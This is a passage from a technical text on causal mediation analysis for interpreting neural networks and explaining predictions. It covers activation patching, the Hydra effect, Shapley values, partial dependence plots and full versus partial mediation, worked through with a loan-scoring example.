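Replacing a component's activity with its activity on a matched input shows what would happen if only that component responded to a specific change, such as "Italy" becoming "France". Of the four replacements, only this one gives a natural indirect effect for a change between two real inputs. The researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant respect, and the experiment can detect only what differs between them. For example, patching between "Italy" and "France" will not reveal a component that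 conveys that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for one.

Some researchers set the component to the value it takes on an arbitrary other prompt, called the donor. This method, resampling, needs no careful pairing of prompts and uses only values that the component actually produces. The results vary a great deal with the donor, so McGrath and colleagues averaged them over 15 donors for each prompt.

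### The same heads with different replacements

Gao and Gao's results show how much this matters. They had identified 67 heads in Qwen3-4B that seemed to do the labelling task between them. To test whether those heads were enough, they kept them at the last position of the prompt and replaced the output of every other head there, more than a thousand in all. They later added further heads to the set. The table shows the margins for two kinds of invented label, rare words such as "zorp" and symbols such as "foo". A matched prompt is another prompt from the same task with the same pair of labels. (For matched prompts, Gao and Gao report changes from the intact margin, which the table converts into margins.)

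| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | None | +1.13 | +0.55 |
| 67 named heads | Average over natural text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Average over natural text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| No heads | Average over natural text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named heads | Average over matched prompts | +0.88 | +0.33 |
| 79 named heads | One matched prompt | +0.67 | +0.27 |
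| Random set of about the same size | One matched prompt | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | One matched prompt | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | One matched prompt | +2.40 | +1.44 |

A margin of +1.13 makes the right label about three times as probable as the wrong one. With natural-text averages, the margin for the 67 named heads was −0.79, which makes the wrong label more than twice as probable as the right one. A random set of heads gave the same result, and so did keeping no heads at all, so the test could not tell a good set from a bad one and does not show that the named heads are useless. Gao and Gao's explanation is that natural-text averages lie 2.5 times further from the heads' usual output than averages over the test prompts do. A thousand such replacements leave the later layers with a state unlike anything they normally receive.

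With matched prompts, 79 named heads keep between a half and three quarters of the margin, while a random set keeps little or none. Part of that improvement could come from the 12 extra heads. The rows with no heads isolate the effect of the replacement, since nothing else differs between them, and for rare words it changes the margin by a full nat.

In the last row, the margin with 189 heads is also more than double that of the intact model, because the remaining heads, on balance, reduce the margin. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough heads to produce the answer, but with so much larger a margin it hardly reproduces what the intact model does.

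Even a matched replacement is easy to get wrong. Gao and Gao's data file stores each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and their first version took replacement activity from the next prompt in the file. For invented labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with another pair of labels, which could only help. For meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", it had the same sentences with the two labels swapped, which injected the opposite rule. Correcting the error moved one result for the 79 heads from 0.49 nats above the intact margin to 0.28 nats below it.

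Averages and single prompts also give different results when the labels are meaningful, with margins 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower for single prompts. Half the time the donor prompt's answer is the other label, so the replaced heads supply evidence for the wrong label, whereas an average supplies no evidence for either. Both results are correct, but averages measure how well the named heads work when information is missing, and single prompts measure how well they work when it is misleading.

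### Swapping one direction at a time

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) use a direction as the mediator. Their prompts contain a false claim that conflicts with what the model learned in training, such as that grass is purple. The high-authority version of the prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, while the low-authority version describes this as an unverified rumour. Models repeat the false claim much more often when given the high-authority version.

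To find the direction, Shih and colleagues took prompts whose claims were true and subtracted the average activation for low authority from the average for high authority. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $s$. The position of an activation $h$ along it is $z = s^\top h$, and the swap replaces only that number:

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

The rest of the low-authority activation $h_L$ is unchanged. They made this swap at eight layers in the same run, and also tried the reverse swap, from low to high.

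To normalise the result, let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the model gives the false answer, and let an arrow mark a swap, with the recipient on the left. The mediation score is the average effect of the two swaps divided by the original gap:

$$M = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{2\,(p_H - p_L)}$$

The first difference is Pearl's natural indirect effect, and the second is the version that starts from the changed run. Averaging them attributes half of any interaction to the mediator. For the patient whose drug works only with aspirin, $M$ would be one half.

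Shih and colleagues often report $2M$ instead and call it "gap closure". Their main figures, 68 percent for Qwen, 56 for Llama and 30 for OLMo, use this scale, on which complete mediation would be 200 percent. Each swap therefore accounts for about a third of the gap in Qwen and about 15 percent in OLMo. This is still far more than chance. In Qwen, $M$ was 0.35 for the authority direction and at most 0.049 for control directions built from ordinary differences between activations.

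They then added directions to capture more of the effect, this time taking them from differences between high- and low-authority prompts with false claims. On 24 subjects that they had not used to find the directions, $M$ rose from 0.326 with one direction to 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. It seems that authority occupies several dimensions and that the first direction missed most of it.

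The control experiment undermines that reading. Shih and colleagues shuffled the "high" and "low" labels on the training activations and derived new directions from them, repeating this 99 times. All 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one with two directions, and 66 did with four. The added directions clearly affect the answer, even for new subjects, but there is no evidence that they are specific to authority. The shuffled directions probably do well because the two prompts in a pair often lead to different answers, so their activations differ in many ways that affect the answer. Each added direction copies more of the donor run, and copying all of them would replace the entire activation at that position. Mediation would then be high whatever the directions represented, much as it is for a whole layer.

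Another of their experiments shows that finding a concept in the activations is not enough either. A direction learned from facts about US states separated high from low authority almost perfectly on facts about countries. But swapping along that direction changed the model's choices by at most 1.4 percentage points, or at most 3.8 when the direction was learned from countries and tested on states. Each swap involved only one layer, so swapping at several layers might have had a larger effect.

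### When later layers compensate

Removing a component may not change a model's output even when the component matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts to measure the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. Here the layer is the treatment. Its direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the model's top answer when every other layer's output is held fixed. A researcher can calculate this by converting the layer's output straight into token scores. Its total effect is the change in the top answer's score when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers recompute their outputs.

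For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising, since removing a layer might break later ones too. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

Their toy model shows how much the two measures can differ. Let $x = u$ and $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $f$ is a backup that outputs 0 if $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. In the intact system, $y = u$ and comes entirely from $x$. Setting $x$ to zero has a direct effect of $-u$ on $y$, but the backup then outputs $u$, so $y$ does not change and the total effect is zero. A researcher who only removed components would conclude that $x$ has no effect on $y$.

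The real model also compensated through its late blocks of ordinary neurons, which tend to lower the score of the top answer but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing. At middle depths the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so removing a layer would show only about 30 percent of its direct effect. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of the network at random, so the earlier hypothesis that models learn to compensate from dropout cannot be a general explanation. The replacement values came from real prompts, so the compensation is probably not just a reaction to a strange input such as a list of zeros.

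Gao and Gao's recent experiments include a milder case. Two heads in Qwen3-4B work out the class of the final sentence, and patching them from a prompt with the opposite class lowered the margin by 0.53 nats. The same patch lowered it by 0.66 nats when the late neuron blocks were held at their original values, so those blocks had been offsetting about a fifth of the effect. As in GPT-2, removing heads one at a time can also miss a large joint effect. For the unnamed heads in two of the middle layers, the separate effects of removal on rare-word prompts added up to −0.01 nats, but removing all of those heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats.

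Someone who plans to delete a component needs to measure its total effect, including any compensation by later layers. Holding those layers fixed is better for learning how the intact model reaches its answer, because the compensation occurs only when something fails.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Mediation analysis can show that a component matters without showing what its activity represents. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed into a general theory, tests a complete hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses by swapping intermediate values.

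Their example has four shapes as input. The algorithm checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs "true" if the two checks agree. The researcher assigns a group of neurons to each check, then picks a base input and a source input. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". Suppose the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches. If the first check takes its value from the source, both checks fail and the algorithm outputs "true". The researcher then takes the activations of the neurons assigned to the first check from the source run and patches them into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also switch to "true".

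The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on every swap. In a network that learned the same task from data, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights. They found the match only after learning a rotation of the network's activations, so the checks corresponded to directions in activation space rather than individual neurons.

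Mediation is the special case with three variables. $X$ combines all the inputs, $Z$ the chosen neurons and $Y$ the outputs, and the model leaves out the rest of the network. If the model is a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, with no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, then the chosen neurons carry the entire effect of the input. This hypothesis is only about the path from input to output, so it doesn't restrict what $Z$ represents.

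A fuller hypothesis also predicts which swaps should have no effect. Two triangles and two squares both count as a match, so swapping the activity of the first check between them should not change the output. Gao and Gao ran such a test on the label positions, which they say store the class of the preceding sentence. They replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class and patched the signal that later heads use to find the matching labels, which lowered the margin by 2.35 nats. When the new sentence had the same class as the old one, no patch changed the margin by more than 0.06 nats.

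## Effects of input features that influence one another

The mediators so far have been parts of a network, but one input feature can also mediate the effect of another. Imagine a bank whose network scores loan applicants from two numbers, education and income. In the world outside the bank, each unit of education raises income by three units. The network adds the education figure to twice the income figure:

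$$\text{income} = 3 \times \text{education}, \qquad \text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{education}$$

An applicant with 2 units of education earns 6 and scores 14. With one more unit of education, the same person would earn 9 and score 21, so the total effect is 7. If education rises to 3 but income stays at 6, the score is 15, so the direct effect is 1. If education stays at 2 but income rises to 9, the score is 20, so the indirect effect is 6.

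Causal attribution estimates how much each input feature affects the output. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, take each feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as covariates. A bank could use the results to explain why it approved John's loan and not Sarah's. The method weights recorded inputs and outputs so that the treatment is no longer related to the other features. In the loan example, those other features include the mediator, so the method aims to estimate the direct effect. But it would fail there because no two applicants have the same income and different education. Running the network on made-up applicants, where possible, avoids that problem.

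### Which effect to report

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only direct effects describe the model. They distinguish the features of a real person from the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. A person's education may affect their income, but typing a different number into the education box does nothing to the income box. An intervention on some inputs $X_T$ therefore leaves the rest, $X_{\bar T}$, distributed as they were:

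$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

Here $do$ marks an intervention and $f$ is the network. The analyst can compute the right-hand side without knowing anything about causes in the outside world.

The loan example gives this argument more force than it might seem to have. Income is always exactly three times education, so several different networks would give every real applicant the same score:

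| What the network computes | Direct effect of education | Total effect of education |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × income + education | 1 | 7 |
| 7 × education | 7 | 7 |
| 7/3 × income | 0 | 7 |

The total effect is the same for these networks, so an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's network uses education at all needs the direct effect. A bank that wants to collect less data also needs it, a use that *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) points out. With the last network in the table, the bank could stop asking about education without changing any score.

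But suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20, and a rejected applicant with a score of 14 asks whether another unit of education would help. The answer is no according to the direct effect, which would raise the score only to 15, but yes according to the total effect, which would raise it to 21. The direct effect describes someone with 3 units of education and an income of 6, and no such person exists in this example. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object to explanations that contain only direct effects because they leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that act mostly through other features.

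Timing matters too. An applicant who finishes a course on Friday and reapplies on Monday, before any pay rise, will score 15.

The total effect also depends on how the applicants' features affect one another, which the bank can't learn from the network. If family wealth produced both education and income, and education had no effect on income, the applicants' data could look the same, but the total effect of education on the score would be 1, not 7. To report a total effect, the bank therefore has to justify a causal model of its applicants as well as describe its network.

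Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions, and some questions need both numbers. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Under the paper's view of fairness, status should have no direct effect on the prediction but may have an indirect effect through education and job. A total effect alone could not show whether the network meets that standard.

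### Sharing out one prediction

An effect compares two values of one feature. Many popular explanations instead take a single prediction and divide its distance from the average prediction among all the features. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by revealing the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders:

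$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The versions differ mainly in how they fill in the unknown features. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the whole population. Conditional ones draw them from cases that share the known values. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues draw them from the distribution that would result from an intervention:

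$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Suppose an applicant's education is one unit above average, which puts their income three units above average, and their score is seven points above average. If education is set first, income rises with it, so education gets all 7 points and income gets 0. If income is set first, education does not change, so income gets 6 points and education gets the remaining 1. Averaging over the two orders gives education 4 points and income 3. The asymmetric version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects.

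| Shapley values | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Causal | 4 | 3 |
| Asymmetric causal | 7 | 0 |

Both sides of the dispute reject the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues show that it can credit an input the network doesn't use. In their example, two binary inputs are always equal and the function returns the first. The second still gets a conditional value of plus or minus one quarter, while its marginal value is zero. Heskes and colleagues object that conditional values cannot distinguish a cause from a correlate. If family wealth caused both education and income, the conditional values would stay at 3.5 each, while the causal values would change to 1 and 6.

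Heskes and colleagues describe a causal Shapley value as an estimate of a feature's total effect. In the loan example, however, education gets a value of 4, while its total effect is 7. The 4 consists of the whole direct effect and half of the indirect effect. Reddy and colleagues explain that the difference arises because the Shapley formula also involves intervening on other features. In this example, income is already fixed in half of the orders when education's turn comes. The 4 is one way to divide credit, and it does not measure how an applicant's score would respond to any change they could make.

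The asymmetric version does give 7, but it can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst then assumes that the first input causally precedes the second but has zero influence on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the network are the same.

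Heskes and colleagues' real-data example is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values, calculated on the assumption that season affects the weather, also credit season and so explain the two days differently. This seems sensible, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. But they did not test whether people find such explanations more useful, and they call for user studies.

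### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction varies with one feature. For each value on the horizontal axis, the analyst sets the feature to that value in every row of a data set, keeps the other columns unchanged, and averages the network's predictions. In the loan example, the line has a slope of 1 for education and 2 for income.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that these plots show natural direct effects on the prediction. A plot also shows the total effect if the plotted feature does not influence any other input. Income does not influence any other input, but education does, and its total effect is seven times the effect its plot shows.

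The plot shows an effect on the real outcome, such as whether the applicant repays the loan, only under further conditions. The network must correctly predict the average outcome for every combination of inputs that the plot uses, including rare ones. The other inputs must also remove any confounding between the plotted feature and the outcome. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* states the rule that causal partial dependence plots must condition on the common causes. If one of the other inputs is a mediator, the plot omits any effect that passes through it.

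Loftus and colleagues illustrate the danger with parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salary $S$. Apart from random noise, the equations are

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

With funding held fixed, higher parental income ($P$) lowers the salary. When funding responds, the salary is $2P^3 - P^2$, which falls slightly until $P = 1/3$ and then rises steeply. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on data from these equations predicted higher salaries as parental income rose, even with funding held fixed, which is the opposite of the true direct effect. The plot described the forest correctly but would mislead anyone who used it to learn about schools. A likely reason for the mismatch is that income and funding rise together in the data, so the forest could partly use one in place of the other, much as the loan networks could.

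Their alternative, the total dependence plot, needs a causal model of the features. Each time the analyst changes the plotted feature, the causal model recomputes the features downstream of it before the network makes its prediction. In the loan example, the line for education would have a slope of 7.

### A network with links between its inputs

An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so within it no input can act through another. Reddy and colleagues add these connections and train them with the rest of the network. They define average total, direct and indirect causal effects, which are Pearl's effects measured from a baseline value of the feature. The mediator is the set of other inputs that the feature directly affects. Reddy and colleagues treat the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is wrong if the inputs interact, as the drug and the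 aspirin did.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the links between inputs stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from the recorded data. In the second, the network uses the links to compute each dependent feature from its causes, and all the weights are trained together. A penalty grows with the gap between the computed and recorded features. For the loan data, the link from education to income would learn the factor 3.

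To estimate an effect, Reddy and colleagues set the feature, compute the features it affects, and leave the others at their averages. Averaging the prediction over all possible inputs would take too long, so they approximate it:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(S)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,\Sigma\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of features under intervention, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the inputs after the intervention, and $\nabla^2 f$ measures the curvature of the network's function. The loan network has no curvature, so only $f(\mu)$ remains. With a baseline of zero, the inputs (1, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 3) for education and income give total, direct and indirect effects of 7, 1 and 6.

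On artificial data in which a feature $W$ affects the outcome only through two others, the method's average error in the total effects was 0.06, against 0.08 for the best earlier methods and 0.26 for causal Shapley values. Removing the outgoing links from $W$ doubled the error for $W$ from 0.04 to 0.08. The method also had the lowest average error on three real or benchmark data sets, about cars, lung disease and proteins, though on lung disease its error was only slightly lower than the next best, at 0.54 against 0.56.

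These comparisons favour the new method because they score every explanation against the total effect. A method that correctly reported education's direct effect of 1 would be marked wrong by 6. The evidence on indirect effects, the subject of the paper, is much weaker. Reddy and colleagues could check them only on the artificial data, where the average error was 1.67 for the new method and 1.72 for causal Shapley values, which did slightly better on a second measure. The true indirect effect of $W$ equals its total effect, yet the error was 3.09 for the indirect effect and 0.04 for the total effect. Either the two comparisons use different scales, or large errors in the direct and indirect effects cancel out.

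The method also requires training a new network, so it cannot explain a network that a bank already uses.

### Where the variation starts

Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) ask in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* how much each feature adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. They compare this to a relay race in which runner A hands over late, B loses more time, and C finishes late. B is responsible only for the delay B added.

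In a causal model, what a feature adds comes from its own background term $U_j$. Saha and colleagues measure the share of the variance in the predictions $\hat Y$ that a set $I$ of background terms explains, and then how much that share grows when $U_j$ joins the set:

$$\phi(I) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid U_I]\big)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}, \qquad \text{ICC}_j = \phi(I \cup \{j\}) - \phi(I)$$

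A term's intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) can depend on which terms are already in the set, so it is averaged over the orders in which terms can be added, as with Shapley values. *Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems* (Rathore, 2025) points out that the definition uses only the features' natural variation and involves no intervention on them.

In the original loan example, income has no variation of its own, so education contributes 100 percent. Suppose instead that income is three times education plus an independent term for luck, where education has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 9. The score is then 7 times education plus 2 times luck, with a variance of 49 + 36 = 85. Education contributes 58 percent and income 42 percent. If luck varied more, income's share would grow even though the network and the effects stayed the same.

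Saha and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden confounders. They compared their contributions with seven other explanation methods by setting the features rated unimportant to zero and measuring how much the prediction changed. With their method, the change was about 7 percent smaller than with the best rival on data about cars and 6 percent smaller on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Nearly all the methods tied on artificial data. The test fits the definition poorly, because setting an input to zero while holding the others fixed measures something close to a direct effect.

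Saha and colleagues' interpretation of the artificial data is also questionable. They say it is expected that both versions of the contribution are almost zero for a feature that affects the outcome only through two others. But their definition credits a root cause with all the variation it passes on. In the loan example with luck, education would still contribute half of the variance if the network used only income.

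### Actual causes of a single decision

A rejected applicant may want to know which facts caused the decision, not how credit divides among all the features. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, answer this with a definition of actual cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

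1. The features have the stated values, and the network makes the prediction.
2. Changing those features would change the prediction, possibly while some other features stay fixed at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition covers both sides of the earlier dispute. It concerns a total effect if no other features are held fixed, and a direct effect if all of them are. A feature can meet the condition in either case, or with only some of the others fixed.

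Their example is an applicant with high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (debt without collateral). The network predicts a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. Lowering the expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, because correcting it brings the risk below 0.5 if unsecured exposure stays absent. Without that condition, correcting the cashflow would create unsecured exposure, given this applicant's background values, and the risk would stay high.

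Finding every such cause is hard because the number of combinations to check grows roughly as $3^n$ for $n$ features. Strobel and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a whole group of combinations at once. They discard the group if the bounds show that the prediction cannot change, and split it if the bounds are inconclusive. With a limit of three minutes per case, this method completed every test with up to 28 features, while checking combinations one by one got no further than 20. In 69 percent of the completed cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that names only one will often be incomplete.

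When the analysis treated the features as independent, it reported 59 percent more causes on artificial data but found only a third of the true minimal ones. Of the sets it reported, 74 percent would change the prediction but contained more features than necessary. Changing one feature can change others downstream, so a single change may have the same effect as changing several.

In another test, a network flagged households in the US food-assistance programme for a review of possible payment errors. Strobel and colleagues based the causal model on the programme's regulations, a more reliable basis than most applications would have. Ignoring the dependencies raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model. The method works only for yes-or-no features, so a bank would have to turn income into a category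 such as "high income" before using it.

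## Full and partial mediation

In full mediation, the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator. In partial mediation, it also acts by other routes. Psychologists usually choose between the two labels with the three regressions that Baron and Kenny described in 1986:

$$\begin{aligned}
Y &= i_1 + cX + e_1 \\
M &= i_2 + aX + e_2 \\
Y &= i_3 + c'X + bM + e_3
\end{aligned}$$

The $i$ terms are constants and the $e$ terms are what the regression leaves unexplained. The total effect is $c$, the direct effect is $c'$ and the indirect effect is $ab$. When the equations are fitted by ordinary linear regression on the same cases, $c = c' + ab$ exactly.

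The analyst first checks that $c$ differs from zero, so that there is an effect to explain, and then that $a$ and $b$ do. If $c'$ is no longer statistically significant, the analyst reports full mediation, and otherwise partial mediation. In *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011) found that, among papers with mediation tests in two leading journals from 2005 to 2009, 36 percent in one journal and 38 percent in the other used these labels.

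One of their examples is an experiment on persuasion. Participants listed either two or ten positive thoughts about an issue, and those asked for ten ended up with less favourable attitudes ($c = -1.18$). The indirect effect through the proposed mediator, confidence in the thoughts, was −0.71. The remaining direct effect of −0.47 was not significant, so this would usually be called full mediation, yet confidence accounted for only 60 percent of the total effect. The experimenters then added a second mediator, the number of negative thoughts that came to mind unprompted. The effect through negative thoughts was −0.84, the effect through confidence alone works out at about −0.59, and the direct effect became +0.26. Researchers who stopped after finding full mediation would have missed the larger indirect effect.

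### Three meanings of "full"

Treating a non-significant coefficient as zero is a statistical mistake, but "full mediation" could mean several things even with perfect data. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) uses the strictest definition, under which the outcome $Y_{x,m}$ in every case depends on the mediator value $m$ but not on the treatment $x$. In one of the paper's applications, researchers told men in Saudi Arabia how open other men were to women working outside the home. The men could then sign their wives up for a job-search service. Full mediation through sign-up would mean that, whether sign-up were fixed at yes or no, the information made no difference to any woman's later job applications.

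A weaker definition requires this only on average. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) describes the case where the mean of $Y_{x,m}$ depends only on $m$. Every average direct effect is then zero, and the total effect equals the indirect effect. That equality alone can also serve as a definition. Researchers use this definition when they patch one component into a network and report that it restores the whole effect, whether or not they call the result full mediation.

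Suppose a change of wording ($X$ from 0 to 1) moves a mediator $M$ from 0 to 2. The network's output is $M + X$ on half the prompts and $M - X$ on the other half.

| Prompts | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second half | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On average, there is no direct effect and the indirect effect equals the total effect. But by the strict definition, mediation is not full on any of the prompts. This could matter a great deal if, for example, the first half of the prompts were about women and the second half about men. Ledermann, Rudaz and Fritz (2025), in *On Partial Versus Full Mediation and the Importance of Effect Sizes*, similarly warn that in human samples, two subgroups with opposite direct effects can together look like full mediation.

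Comparing whole distributions of outputs, not just their means, would detect the direct effects in this example, because they spread the outputs out. It would miss a case where the direct effect moves half the outputs from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0. In studies of people, Kwon and Roth can only calculate a lower bound on the share of cases that the treatment affects directly. In a network, a researcher can run each changed prompt with the mediator at its original value and count how often the output differs from the original. But the strict definition of full mediation covers every possible mediator value, so a finite number of patched runs can refute full mediation but not prove it.

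The two average definitions also come apart when the treatment and the mediator interact. For the drug that works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but so is the natural indirect effect, while the total effect is 1. The reverse happens if the outcome is 1 whenever either the treatment or the mediator is 1, and the mediator copies the treatment. Then

$$\text{TE} = 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = 1.$$

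In a network with a backup for one of its components, the mediator and the direct route could each account for the whole effect on its own.

The label can even depend on where the treatment starts. On the web page about mediation that he maintains, Kenny (2025) gives the equations

$$M = -1 + 0.4X, \qquad Y = 0.3M + 0.12X + 0.12XM$$

Without random noise, one more unit of $X$ changes $Y$ directly by $0.12 + 0.12m$ when the mediator is held at $m$. The same system shows complete mediation at $X = 0$, where the mediator is −1 and the direct effect is zero, and partial mediation at $X = 1$, where the mediator is −0.6 and the direct effect is 0.048.

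### Routes that cancel

If the indirect effect is +2 and the direct effect is −2, the total effect is zero. An analyst who follows Baron and Kenny's steps would stop at the first, which tests for a total effect, even though the treatment affects the outcome both directly and through the mediator. Kenny calls this "inconsistent mediation", meaning that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

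Two mediators can also have opposite effects. Ledermann and colleagues cite a programme meant to keep young athletes off steroids. It gave them more reasons to avoid steroids but also more reasons to use them, and these two sets of reasons had opposite effects on the athletes' intentions.

The proportion mediated, a popular summary, is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is unreliable when the direct and indirect effects cancel. If the indirect effect is +2 and the direct effect is −2, the total is 0 and the proportion is undefined. With a direct effect of −1.9 the proportion would be 2,000 percent, and with −2.1 it would be −2,000 percent, although the indirect effect is the same in all three cases. Kenny advises against calculating the proportion unless the total effect is at least 0.2 in standardised units. This helps with the instability but doesn't solve the general problem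 of effects with opposite signs. For example, an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of −1 still give 200 percent.

Proportions above 100 percent also occur in real networks. In a name-completion task, replacing the activity of the 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit had 129 percent of the effect of replacing all 144 heads.

The proportion also depends on the scale. Suppose two neurons each multiply the odds of a word by 10, and together multiply them by 100. Each neuron then has 9 percent of the total effect on Vig and colleagues' scale (9 out of 99), but half on a logarithmic scale. Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately, on a stated scale, avoids the division.

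### When full mediation is guaranteed

Full mediation would be a surprising finding in a study of people, but a network's architecture can guarantee it. If all information has to pass through a layer, that whole layer is a full mediator even by the strict definition.

Finding full mediation is informative only if the mediator could have failed to carry the effect. A single neuron that carried the whole difference between "nurse" and "man" would be remarkable, because thousands of other neurons could have carried some of it. A larger mediator can be informative if researchers know what it represents.

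Concept bottleneck models are meant to provide that second kind of knowledge. They have a layer of named concepts between the input and the output. To classify a photograph of a bird, for example, the model first estimates 112 attributes such as "has yellow belly" and "has pointed beak", and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. By design, the photograph has no direct effect on the prediction. But this doesn't show which concepts carry the effect, or whether each one carries only what its name suggests. A model could detect a cardinal's red plumage correctly every time and still classify the bird by its crest.

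### Training concepts to carry their own effects

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tried to fix this by using mediation analysis during training and as a test afterwards. Their system, CCW-Net, freezes a trained network and replaces its final stage. A new encoder turns the network's last internal layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can express how. A new output stage, an attention head, computes the answer from these vectors only. The explanations therefore apply to the new output stage, which learns to imitate expert outputs, and not to the stage it replaced.

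Write $h(M)$ for the output given all the concept vectors, $h(\mathbf{0})$ for the output when every vector is zero, and $\Delta_j$ for the change from $h(\mathbf{0})$ when only concept $j$ has its actual vector. The training data contain labels for which concepts are present, along with the expert output $Y$. Besides learning the task and the labels, the system minimises three main alignment losses:

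$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{nec}} &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ \text{absent}} \big\| h(M_{j \leftarrow \tilde M_j}) - h(M) \big\|^2\Big] \\
L_{\text{suf}} &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| h(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j - Y \big\|^2\Big] \\
L_{\text{ind}} &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| h(M) - h(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_j \Delta_j \big\|^2\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The necessity loss penalises any change in the output when an absent concept's vector is replaced with $\tilde M_j$, a vector the concept might have if it were present. A separate generative model, trained on the encoder's vectors, supplies these replacements. The sufficiency loss requires the contributions of the present concepts to add up to the expert output. The independence loss requires the contributions of all concepts to sum to their joint effect, a property that GPT-2's neurons lacked. An optional fourth loss penalises a present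 concept that contributes less than an equal share, so that no single concept accounts for the whole output.

The necessity loss is odd because it trains the system not to react when someone switches on a concept. If a pilot switched on the "climb" concept, one would expect the aircraft to climb. The loss also conflicts with the other two. An output stage that simply added up the concepts could not ignore a concept that someone had switched on and also rely on it when it was really present. The losses have small weights, so training presumably reaches a compromise between them.

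### Measuring each concept's share

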